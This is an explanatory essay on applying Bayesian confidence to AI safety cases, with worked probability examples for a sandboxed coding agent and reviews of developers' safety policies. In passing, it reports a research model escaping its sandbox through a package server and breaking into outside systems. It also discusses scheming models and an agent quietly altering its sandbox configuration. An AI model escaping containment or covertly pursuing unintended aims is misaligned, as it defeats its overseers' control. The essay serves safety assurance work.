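# Bayesian confidence in AI safety arguments: how well a claim is supported and where it holds

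## What a safety argument is and what a probability adds to it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for systems whose failure could kill people or do serious damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and lists carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building among the fields that have since adopted it. AI developers began writing safety cases in about 2024.

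An assessor using Bayesian methods estimates the probability that such an argument's conclusion is true. This probability is usually called confidence. It can be no better than the argument it describes, so it helps to set out the argument before calculating a confidence.

### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants an AI coding agent to maintain its internal software. The agent is a language model that uses tools to read bug reports, edit code, run tests and submit changes. The company has frozen the version, so it will use the same agent it assesses. The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that should cut it off from everything except the code. A small safety case for this agent could run as follows.

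- Top claim: the agent is safe enough to maintain the company's internal software.
  - Argument step: divide the claim by hazard. Sideclaim: the list of hazards is complete.
    - Subclaim 1: the agent rarely submits a change that damages the software.
      - Evidence: its results on a set of past maintenance tasks. Sideclaim: those tasks resemble the ones to come.
    - Subclaim 2: the agent cannot act outside its sandbox.
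      - Evidence: a security team tried to break out and failed. Sideclaim: the sandbox in use has the same settings as the one the team attacked.

This layout is called claims-argument-evidence notation. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument is the reason a claim follows from what is beneath it. Writers sometimes omit the argument. Feakins and colleagues point to a framework for AI safety cases that puts evidence under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between.

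Evidence never directly supports the useful claim in a safety argument, so *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses two steps to connect them. The first states what was measured, such as "the agent made no damaging change on the test tasks". The second infers a useful claim from that measurement, such as "the agent rarely makes damaging changes at work", and this inference needs its own justification.

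A sideclaim is a stated condition that must hold for a step to be sound. Logically it is one more premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby write it separately because the remaining doubt is so often about the conditions on a step. In their example, an argument that addresses hazards one by one needs the sideclaim that someone has identified all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. The combinations are easy to miss. In the coding example, the agent might submit a harmless-looking change to the script that configures its sandbox, and someone checking either subclaim alone would not notice this possibility.

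A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. A good defeater for subclaim 2 is that the agent downloads software packages from an internal server that has an internet connection. "AI is unpredictable" is too vague to count. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a research model inside OpenAI reached the internet through such a package server during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company in the example could defeat the defeater by closing the route and repeating the attack, or it could argue that the remaining danger is negligible and record it as a residual doubt. If it can do neither, subclaim 2 is no longer supported, and neither is the top claim.

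### Safety cases at AI companies in late 2026

The method appealed to AI developers partly because of its record elsewhere and partly because it does not require anyone to specify the tests in advance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies to write and share safety cases, and governments to consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the best existing ones. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on safety cases the same year.

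Company policies now use the idea to varying degrees. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a supplemental safety case once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, a level of ability that could bring a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) had already required a corporate governance body to approve the case before general release. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still the newest listed on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" at each of several capability thresholds. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify which evaluations or safeguards will be needed, and that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

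OpenAI took up the subject later, after the July break-in. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. According to 日本時事新聞, it divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use, and a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

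Feakins and colleagues argued in March 2026 that safety cases for frontier AI omit much of the practice used in established industries. In those industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly justify a finished model at the moment of release. Feakins and colleagues say that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. They add that AI researchers defend safety cases by citing their success in other industries, and that this defence fails if the researchers don't use the techniques that succeeded there.

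Some of the departure may be unavoidable, because language models are less well understood than I-beams and turbine blades. But the criticism applies to at least one current policy. Google's policy requires a judgement that misuse safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable for external deployment, but does not require that judgement for internal deployment or further development. OpenAI's proposals from September and November partly address the criticism because they also cover training.

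Other critics doubt that better practice would be enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Westover expects that commercial pressure would lead auditors to approve dangerous models based on unprincipled judgements. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, thinks that applying safety engineering methods to a highly capable system immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. If either is right, adding a probability to a safety argument will not fix the argument's flaws.

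Even when an argument is worth assessing, words alone leave much unclear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like the tree above. One chapter makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, the problem of models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely". It rests on four subclaims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four lines of evidence of that quality may add up to "very unlikely", or they may overlap too heavily to do so, and a reader who has only these words cannot check which is true.

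### Probability as degree of belief

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines confidence in a claim X as the assessor's subjective estimate of the probability that X is true, written P(X). This is a degree of belief, not a frequency, because the frozen coding agent either is or is not safe enough for its job, and there is no long series of identical companies with identical agents in which to count successes. Two assessors can hold different values without either making an arithmetic error. Bloomfield and Rushby would like them to reach a consensus by rational methods, but do not claim that the result is an objective measurement.

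Degrees of belief still have to obey the laws of probability. The law that matters most here is Bayes' theorem, which fixes how far a piece of evidence E should move belief in a claim C. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false (¬C means "C is false"):

P(C | E) / P(¬C | E) = [P(C) / P(¬C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

The posterior odds, on the left, take the evidence into account. The prior odds, the first factor on the right, are the odds before the evidence came in. The likelihood ratio, the last factor, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

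For example, suppose an assessor starts with a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, that the sandbox has no usable hole. A security team then spends two weeks trying to get out and fails. If there is no hole, the team was bound to fail, so P(E | C) = 1. The assessor thinks this team would miss an existing hole one time in five, so P(E | ¬C) = 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, so the posterior odds are 5 × 4 = 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

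Suppose the team was less skilled and would have missed a hole four times in five. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.25, the posterior odds to 5 to 1, and the probability to 83%. The team reports the same failure to find a hole in both cases, but a less skilled team's failure would have been less surprising if the sandbox were faulty. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one before checking anything else about it. They use the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a measure due to the statistician I. J. Good. It is zero when the evidence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, and such evidence should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

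Assessors need a prior, even though it is a judgement made before the evidence in hand, and aviation shows why. The most serious failures of an airliner's systems must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a system has run for n hours without failure, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failure is only about 50%. Showing that an airliner is safe enough by testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Regulators do certify aircraft, and the safety record supports their decisions, because they start with justified confidence that the design contains few or no critical faults. Combined with that confidence, modest testing supports a much stronger claim than it would alone.

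### Bayesian networks

Real arguments involve several uncertain quantities, which a Bayesian network represents as a graph. Each node is one quantity, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second depends directly on the first. Following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the nodes that point to it. The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

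Three nodes are enough for subclaim 1. Let C be "the agent rarely does damage", R be the sideclaim "the tests resemble real work", and E be "the agent passes the tests". Arrows run from C to E and from R to E, and

P(C, R, E) = P(C) × P(R) × P(E | C, R).

Suppose P(C) is 0.5 and P(R) is 0.9. If the tests are realistic, a good agent passes with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If the tests are unrealistic, for example because they are too easy, either agent passes with probability 0.7. Averaging over R, a good agent passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88, and a bad one with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16.

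The likelihood ratio has fallen from 9 to 5.5. A pass now raises confidence in the agent to about 85%, where realistic tests would have raised it to 90%. It also lowers confidence in the tests from 90% to about 87%, because a pass is some evidence that they were too easy. The network makes this second adjustment automatically, while few people would think to make it in their heads. The adjustment is only right if the network's tables are right, and the numbers in them are judgements too.

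### Probabilities inside the claim and about the claim

Unlike the claims discussed so far, many safety claims contain numbers. The claim "the agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks" includes a probability of failure, while "we are 95% sure of that" gives the probability that the claim is true. Confusing the two is probably the most common way to misread a figure in this field.

They describe different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself. Even if the company knew that the agent fails exactly once in 2,000 tasks, it could not tell whether the agent would fail tomorrow's task. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the company's own ignorance, since it does not know the failure rate or whether its tests were any good. More testing can reduce this ignorance without making the agent any more reliable.

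Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish internal from external assessments by where the probability appears. In an internal assessment, it is part of the top claim, as in the safety cases for some nuclear systems, which state a probability of failure on demand. The evidence and lower claims must then also contain probabilities, and the theories cited in the argument determine how these propagate upward. In an external assessment, the top claim is unconditional, such as "the system is correct", and the assessor assigns a degree of belief to it from outside the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible to combine the two approaches, handling uncertainty in the world internally and uncertainty about the world externally. For example, "we are 95% sure that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks" combines an internal failure rate with an external 95% degree of belief.

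The two figures move independently. Changing 1,000 to 10,000 makes the claim more demanding and does nothing for its support. Nor does a small figure inside the claim make up for doubt about it. Someone who is 95% sure of the claim and knows nothing about what happens if it is false has to allow for an agent that, in the remaining 5% of cases, fails every time. The chance of failure on the next task could then be as high as

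0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051,

or about one in 20. That is a pessimistic reading. But almost all of the risk in it comes from the 5%, and a reader who looks only at "once in 1,000" will not see it.

Some safety specialists would rather not have such figures at all, because they suggest a precision that nobody has. Bloomfield and Rushby recall historical examples that support each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the words "fair chance" differently, with bad results. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers worried about how seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty instead of answering the engineers' objection on its merits.

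### Assurance 2.0: soundness, doubts, then numbers

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases, guards against this by putting the numbers last.

Assessors begin with the argument's logic. An argument is valid if every piece connects, there is a single top claim, and the branches end in evidence or declared assumptions. It is sound if its premises are also true of the actual system. Bloomfield and Rushby require that, in each step, the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and the sideclaim are true. They consider a step either fallacious or missing a subclaim if its subclaims only "strongly suggest" the parent.

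To keep this manageable, they allow only a few kinds of step. A decomposition step splits a claim into parts, as the coding example does with hazards. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, as in the move from test results to behaviour at work. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, which is necessary in the coding example because "safe enough" and "rarely" could mean many things. The other two original kinds are calculation steps and steps that bring in evidence. They later added a step for defeaters.

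Assessors then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, and the developers answer them until the case is indefeasible. Bloomfield and Rushby use this term for a case where no credible new information would change the decision. The standard is demanding, but they point out that a case can meet it and still be uncertain, because the sensors may fail or the evidence may be less conclusive than everyone thought. A probability can express that remaining uncertainty.

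Assessors assign probabilities only after they have examined the logic, so the probabilities don't have to substitute for that examination, as they partly must in most other methods. Assessors work upward from the evidence to the top claim, using rules that depend on how the subclaims are related. They can use the results to find the weakest branch of the argument or decide whether another month of testing would be worthwhile. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on sound logic for every system but accept less evidence and rigour for less dangerous ones, and probabilities help assessors justify how much less. A surprising probability can also lead assessors to re-examine the logic and find, for instance, that they assumed a part never fails when they should have used a failure rate.

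Bloomfield and Rushby designed the method mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls and reactor protection, and they say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody understands a large language model that well. The company in the example might come close to understanding the sandbox that well, since it is ordinary software with settings that people can read. The company's evidence about the agent's own behaviour is mostly test results, so subclaim 1 depends the most on its sideclaims and has the most doubt for a probability to account for.

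## Stating the claim: strength, threshold and scope

Subclaim 1 of the small safety case was that the coding agent "rarely" submits a change that damages the software. Two assessors could both be 95% sure of that and mean different things. One might mean one bad change in a hundred on any job the company assigns, while the other might mean one in ten thousand, and only when the agent is fixing small bugs. Before anyone estimates a probability, the company has to state the claim precisely enough that it is definitely either true or false.

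A better claim is that this fixed version of the agent takes a harmful action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 maintenance tasks of listed kinds over three months. The threshold is 1 in 1,000. The scope consists of the version, the listed tasks, the users, the environment and the three months. Confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to the whole claim, and is not part of the claim itself. An assessment has to report all three, because a change in one may not show in the others. If the company adds database migrations to the list of tasks and still quotes "95% confidence in 1 in 1,000", neither number changes, but the evidence no longer matches the scope.

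### The ISO definition of a claim

The international standard for assurance vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), covers most of this in its definition of a claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement that the values of some "unambiguously defined property" stay within limits for a stated duration and under stated conditions. It also limits the uncertainty about whether they will. In the coding example, the property is the share of tasks in which the agent takes a harmful action, the limit is 1 in 1,000, the duration is three months, and the conditions are the rest of the scope.

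The part about uncertainty is awkward because it allows someone to write "the rate is below 1 in 1,000, with at least 95% confidence" and call all of that the claim. If an assessor then reports being 80% sure of the claim, it is hard to know what the 80% refers to. It is simpler if the claim describes only the agent, and confidence in the claim is stated separately.

The end of the definition, which covers duration and conditions, is the easiest part to leave out. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) omits it when giving the definition, so the short version includes a property, a limit and an uncertainty but no scope. The paper discusses scope elsewhere, but a developer who copied the short version could write a well-formed claim that doesn't indicate when or where it holds. Anyone citing the standard should also name the edition, since ISO/IEC/IEEE's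 *Systems and software engineering* (2025) replaced the 2019 text in December 2025 and changed some of the definitions.

### Demanding claims and well-supported claims

Safety engineers often call a claim "strong" when they mean that a system must perform very well for the claim to be true. In this sense, "fails less than once in 100,000 uses" is a stronger claim than "fails less than once in 1,000 uses", even if nobody has any evidence for it. Calling such a claim "demanding" is clearer and leaves "strength" to mean how well a claim is supported.

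*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for a developer. One is to make a very demanding claim, such as "the deployed system does not pose any cyber risk", and accept less confidence in it. The other is to claim less with more confidence, for example that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated number of deaths is at most some percentage.

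Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that the system will be safe as a function of two probabilities, one for the claim and one for confidence in the argument supporting it. They don't specify the function, so a developer can't use their formula to determine which strategy is better.

The designers of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor eventually adopted the second strategy in the early 1990s (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*). The reactor's main protection system ran on software and was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler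 hardware backup could justify a more demanding claim of its own. The regulators accepted the new figure, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence.

Loosening the threshold produced a claim that the evidence could support, but it did not improve the software. The plant was still safe enough because the backup provided the rest of the protection it needed. An AI developer who loosens a threshold without such a backup accepts more risk.

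Nobody at Sizewell wrote down how confident they were. Bishop and colleagues list questions that had no clear answer, including how sure the assessor was of the 1 in 1,000 figure and how sure the regulator needed to be. British safety law already included the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A study group was set up after the licensing and discussed a companion principle, "as confident as reasonably practicable", but nobody had adopted it by the time the paper appeared.

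### How much failure a doubt allows

Bishop and colleagues also give a way to compare the two strategies, at least in the worst case. Let P be the agent's true, unknown rate of harmful action. Suppose the assessor commits only to the statement that P is at most y with probability 1 − x, where y is the threshold and x is the doubt.

If the assessor knew P, the probability of harm on the next task would just be P. Since P is unknown, that probability is the average of P over everything the assessor thinks possible, weighted by how probable each value is. The single statement leaves room for many different averages. The largest comes from spreading belief as pessimistically as the statement allows. A total of 1 − x has to lie at or below y, and it raises the average most if all of it lies exactly at y. The remaining x can lie anywhere above y, and it raises the average most at P = 1, which would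 be an agent that does harm on every task. So

probability of harm on the next task ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

For 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000, x is 0.05 and y is 0.001, which gives the 5.1% of the previous section.

The formula treats x and y the same way, so a percentage point of doubt raises the bound as much as a percentage point of failure probability. In practice the doubt is usually far larger. At one stage of the Sizewell discussions, people seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as the true figure. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert would need to be 99.91% confident of 1 in 10,000 to treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe upper bound.

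Barrett and colleagues' two strategies are now easy to compare. Suppose an assessor has settled beliefs about the agent and can state them at any of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Confidence | Worst-case probability of harm on the next task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 20.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 2.0% |

All three rows describe the same agent, evidence and assessor. Confidence can only rise or stay level as the threshold loosens, because any agent that meets 1 in 10,000 also meets 1 in 1,000. A developer who reports that confidence has gone from 80% to 95% may therefore have changed only the threshold. The least demanding claim gives the best guarantee here, which most people would not guess from the first column.

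The assessor can do better by committing to all three rows at once. In the worst case, 80% of belief is then at a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, 15% at 1 in 1,000, 4% at 1 in 100 and the last 1% at certain harm. The average is 0.00008 + 0.00015 + 0.0004 + 0.01, or about 1.1%. Almost all of that still comes from the last 1% of belief, so the assessor's view of very bad agents matters more than whether the threshold is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

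A little evidence rules out the most extreme part of this worst case. An agent that does harm on every task can't complete even one harmlessly, so a single harmless task rules out P = 1, provided that someone would have noticed any harm. The worst case is then an agent that does harm often but could plausibly have got through the first task. With 95% confidence in a harm rate below 1 in 1,000, one harmless task, drawn at random from real use, lowers the bound from 5.1% to about 1.4%, and the worst case becomes an agent that does harm about half the time. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident of a failure rate below 1 in 2,000. The bound starts at about 1.05% and falls to 0.057% after 50 demands without failure. It can't fall below 1 in 2,000 however long the run continues, because the worst case places the expert's 99% belief exactly at that rate.

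The 5.1% also applies only to the next task. Bishop and colleagues warn against treating it as a fixed rate, which would make the probability of 100 tasks without harm 0.949^100, or about 0.5%. The doubt is about which kind of agent the company has, and the company has the same agent on every task. In the worst case, there is a 95% probability that the agent does harm once in 1,000 tasks, and such an agent completes 100 tasks without harm with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. The probability of 100 harmless tasks is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%.

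### What belongs in the scope

These numbers mean nothing until the scope is fixed, and the effect of changing the scope is harder to predict than the effect of changing the threshold. Narrowing the scope can't make a claim that something never happens less probable, but it can make a claim about a rate less probable. Suppose an agent does harm in 1 in 5,000 bug fixes and 1 in 500 updates to the outside software packages its company uses. If bug fixes are 90% of the work and updates are the rest, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00038, well below 1 in 1,000. The claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would be false for the same agent if the company narrowed the scope to package updates, or if the scope stayed the same but updates grew to half the work, which would raise the rate to 0.0011.

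The scope of a rate claim has to include the operational profile, meaning the probability of each kind of task in actual use, and not just a list of permitted tasks. The company also has to decide whether the threshold applies to the average over the whole mix of tasks or to each kind of task separately. The second requirement is much more demanding.

Even careful developers leave out parts of the scope. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) reported on an external review of a published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend, and an inability case argues that a system can't cause a given harm. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both top human-level stealth and basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that this model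 did not have both. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They praised it for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weak points, but had trouble working out what it covered.

The case never defined "severe harm". Google DeepMind had elsewhere described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide what qualifies. The reviewers replied that, without a social consensus, the developer has to state the scale of harm it means. To continue, they defined severe harm themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

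Whether the reviewers' own counterexamples count as severe harm depends on the definition. To dispute the premise that severe harm takes great stealth, they cite two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a bad software deployment. The reviewers present both as severe harm, but the Knight Capital loss is less than half of their own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike case is enough to make their point, but readers can tell that the other case falls short only because the reviewers stated a figure.

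The system boundary was also unclear. "AI model" might have meant the language model alone, or the model with its tools, long-term memory, guardrails and scaffold (the surrounding software that lets it act). A test of the language model alone may reveal little about what it can do with a memory and a command line.

The environment was "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. The phrase could cover a few researchers or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and is responsible for Android, Chrome and Search. A single bad change could do far more damage if the model were used across Google, so an assessor would want much better evidence before accepting the same claim there. The reviewers also found it unclear whether the case covered a human misusing a scheming model, or harm from plain mistakes.

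The reviewers also question how long the claim would hold. According to the model card (the document published with the model), if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test will also stay below the relevant capability level. The reviewers object that a model's awareness of its situation and some of the abilities behind stealth make it more useful, so the developer is actively working to increase them. They want a safety case to include an argument about what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

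The reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise. Some of these gaps are easier to excuse if it was research, but they would still stop anyone from putting a useful probability on the top claim.

### Whether context can have a probability

Writers on safety cases often call the material in a scope statement "context", and they disagree about whether an assessor can be uncertain about it.

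Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, say no and give the most precise account of why. They assume that someone could translate every statement in a safety case into a formula of a logical language. They then use the term "model" as mathematical logic does, for a structure that fixes which things exist and which statements about them hold. One such model, M, represents the real system and its surroundings. A claim q is true if M satisfies q, but engineers know M only in part.

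Context enters as a set of axioms, A. An axiom restricts the models under consideration to those that satisfy it. If E is the evidence, belief in the claim is

P(M satisfies q | M satisfies A and M satisfies E),

or P(q | A, E) for short. Everything after the bar counts as given. When Nešić and colleagues turn a safety case into a Bayesian network, they set each axiom to "satisfied" with probability 1, so no doubt can enter there.

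In one of their examples, the top claim is that all identified hazards are sufficiently mitigated, and the context lists those hazards as H1 and H2. Nobody can judge the claim without that context, because "identified" would have no meaning. If an unidentified third hazard turns up, the claim is still true, even though people may get hurt.

Other methods allow doubt about context. Nešić and colleagues mention one that includes uncertainty about whether the context is appropriate and trustworthy. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose writing a separate confidence argument, linked to the safety argument, to justify trust in the safety argument's individual parts. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses their scheme and says that a confidence argument has to justify the evidence, the inferences and the "asserted context". A note to the 2019 ISO definition also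 allows for uncertainty about a claim's duration and conditions.

Much of this dispute comes from using one word for two kinds of statement. "The claim covers bug fixes and package updates" is a stipulation. The company decides it, so no observation could show it to be false, and a probability for it would be meaningless. "For the next three months, employees will give the agent only bug fixes and package updates" is a prediction that may well be wrong. Nešić and colleagues require the safety case to argue separately for conditions of this second kind, such as the quality of a testing tool, rather than include them among the axioms. In their worked example, they give such claims a probability of 0.99. Assurance 2.0 calls them sideclaims.

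Their discipline is worth keeping, as long as assessors are strict about what counts as an axiom. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the agent meets its threshold if the sandbox has the specified settings, and 98% confident that it has them. The probability that the sandbox has those settings and the agent meets its threshold is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. A company that made the settings an axiom could correctly report 95%, even if its staff suspected that the settings were wrong. If the company reported only 93%, a reader could not tell whether to ask for more tests of the agent or a check of the sandbox. The company should report the 95% and the 98% separately, and include the product if a decision depends on it.

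Estimating how often the agent might fail under untested conditions is a separate problem. It requires evidence about those conditions, not just a better definition.

### The RobotCorp claim

A trial published in August 2026 shows what a more complete claim looks like. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write its product code. They first considered reusing Google DeepMind's scheming case, but it had unresolved defeaters and the wrong scope. Google DeepMind had made the claim for use inside Google, where it could assume Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. The harm threshold of about $1 billion was also far too high for a company whose products could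 crush someone's hand.

RobotCorp's top claim is that its agent has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products the agent helped make. The agent is a specific combination of model version, scaffold and permissions. The claim covers updates during the three months, but an updated agent can only propose changes until it passes validation again. The system boundary includes the configured agent, the monitoring of its code and security, and safety features on the robots. The internet, the rest of the company and the model as supplied by Google count as environment.

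This settles nearly everything the reviewers of the Google DeepMind case had to guess at. The timing is still a little unclear, because the claim covers harm "over the next 3 months" while the definition counts harm over the life of the robots. Code the agent writes in its second month could injure someone five years later, which should apparently count under the definition. A claim about an agent that produces lasting work needs one period for the work and another for its consequences.

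The bigger gap in the RobotCorp case is that it has no confidence figure, although its threshold is precise and its scope nearly complete. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues list as an open defeater that the figure of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation and that nobody has assessed confidence in it. They say the case was too immature for that. In some industries, a standard would help with the threshold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that carmakers and aircraft software developers can justify a probability indirectly, by following a standard that specifies how much rigour a given risk requires, but that frontier AI has no such standard. Bishop and colleagues found that even where standards exist, they generally don't address confidence.

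RobotCorp's threshold is also hard to compare with the coding agent's, because RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to three months of work and the coding agent's limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to each task. If an agent does 2,000 tasks in three months, each with the same independent chance of causing harm, then keeping the total risk below 1 in 10,000 requires keeping the risk per task below about 1 in 20 million. Per task, RobotCorp's threshold is then 20,000 times lower than the coding agent's, not ten times. The two claims also concern different events, since a harmful action by the coding agent might do no more than waste an afternoon's work.

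### The coding agent's claim in full

The company can use those lessons to state its own claim: the agent takes a harmful action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 maintenance tasks, on average over the stated mix of tasks. The terms are defined below.

- System: one frozen model version with its scaffold, tools, permissions and sandbox settings. Any change to these ends the claim.
- Harmful action: submitting a change that would destroy data, open a security hole or take a service down, or doing anything outside the sandbox. A harmful change counts even if a human reviewer stops it.
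- Tasks: bug fixes (70%), package updates (20%) and new tests (10%), all on the company's internal software.
- Users: the company's own maintenance staff. Bug reports from outsiders, which could contain planted instructions, are out of scope.
- Period: three months from the first day of use, or about 2,000 tasks. Harm counts whenever it comes to light, if the agent's action fell within the period.

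Counting harmful changes that a reviewer stops makes the claim more demanding, but keeps it specific to the agent. If the claim counted only changes that got past the reviewer, a company with careless reviewers could not rely on the figure, and neither could this company after its best reviewer left.

The claim is about the agent's underlying rate of harmful actions, not how many it takes in the three months. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 satisfies the claim, but has about a 26% chance of taking a harmful action in two or more of its 2,000 tasks. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 does not satisfy it, but has about a 14% chance of finishing the three months without a harmful action.

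## Setting a prior on the failure rate and updating it with tests

Before deploying the agent, the company tests it on 1,000 maintenance tasks drawn at random from the stated mix and checks every result. The agent takes no harmful action. An assessor must now estimate the probability that the agent's true rate of harmful action, p, is below 1 in 1,000.

An agent with exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm on each task would still pass 1,000 tests in a row about 37% of the time, so a clean record of that length does not establish that the rate is lower. In general, an agent with failure rate p passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that every task carries the same chance of harm and no outcome affects another. Bayes' theorem combines this probability with a prior. Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, the prior has to be a probability distribution over that whole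 range.

### Starting from a uniform prior

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally probable. Multiplying it by (1 − p)^n and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives a posterior density of (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The area under this curve from 0 to b is the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most b:

P(p ≤ b | n passes) = 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1).

For b = 1 in 1,000, confidence is about 63% after 1,000 passes. It reaches 95% after 2,994.

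The assessor can easily account for failures because the uniform prior belongs to the beta family of distributions. A beta density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and the uniform prior has α = β = 1. If the agent does harm in k of n tasks, the assessor adds k to α and n − k to β. One harmful action in the 1,000 tasks would lower confidence from 63% to 26%, and the assessor would need 4,741 tasks in total to reach 95%.

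After a harmful action, the company would probably repair the agent and restart its count of clean tasks. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing. If the harmful action came on task 1,000, restarting the count would require 2,994 clean tasks after the repair, while keeping the record would require 3,741.

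### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

A uniform prior makes strong assumptions about the agent, even though it sounds neutral. Before any testing, it gives the company's claim a probability of 0.1%, and it gives a 50% probability that the agent does harm on more than half of its tasks. That is too pessimistic for an agent that anyone would bother to test.

Other priors could equally be called neutral. The Jeffreys prior, a beta distribution with α = β = 0.5 that some regulatory guidance suggests, gives 84% confidence after the same 1,000 passes. An assessor could also treat each order of magnitude between one in a million and 1 as equally probable, which gives 97%. Only the prior differs between the three calculations, so it accounts for the entire gap between 63% and 97%.

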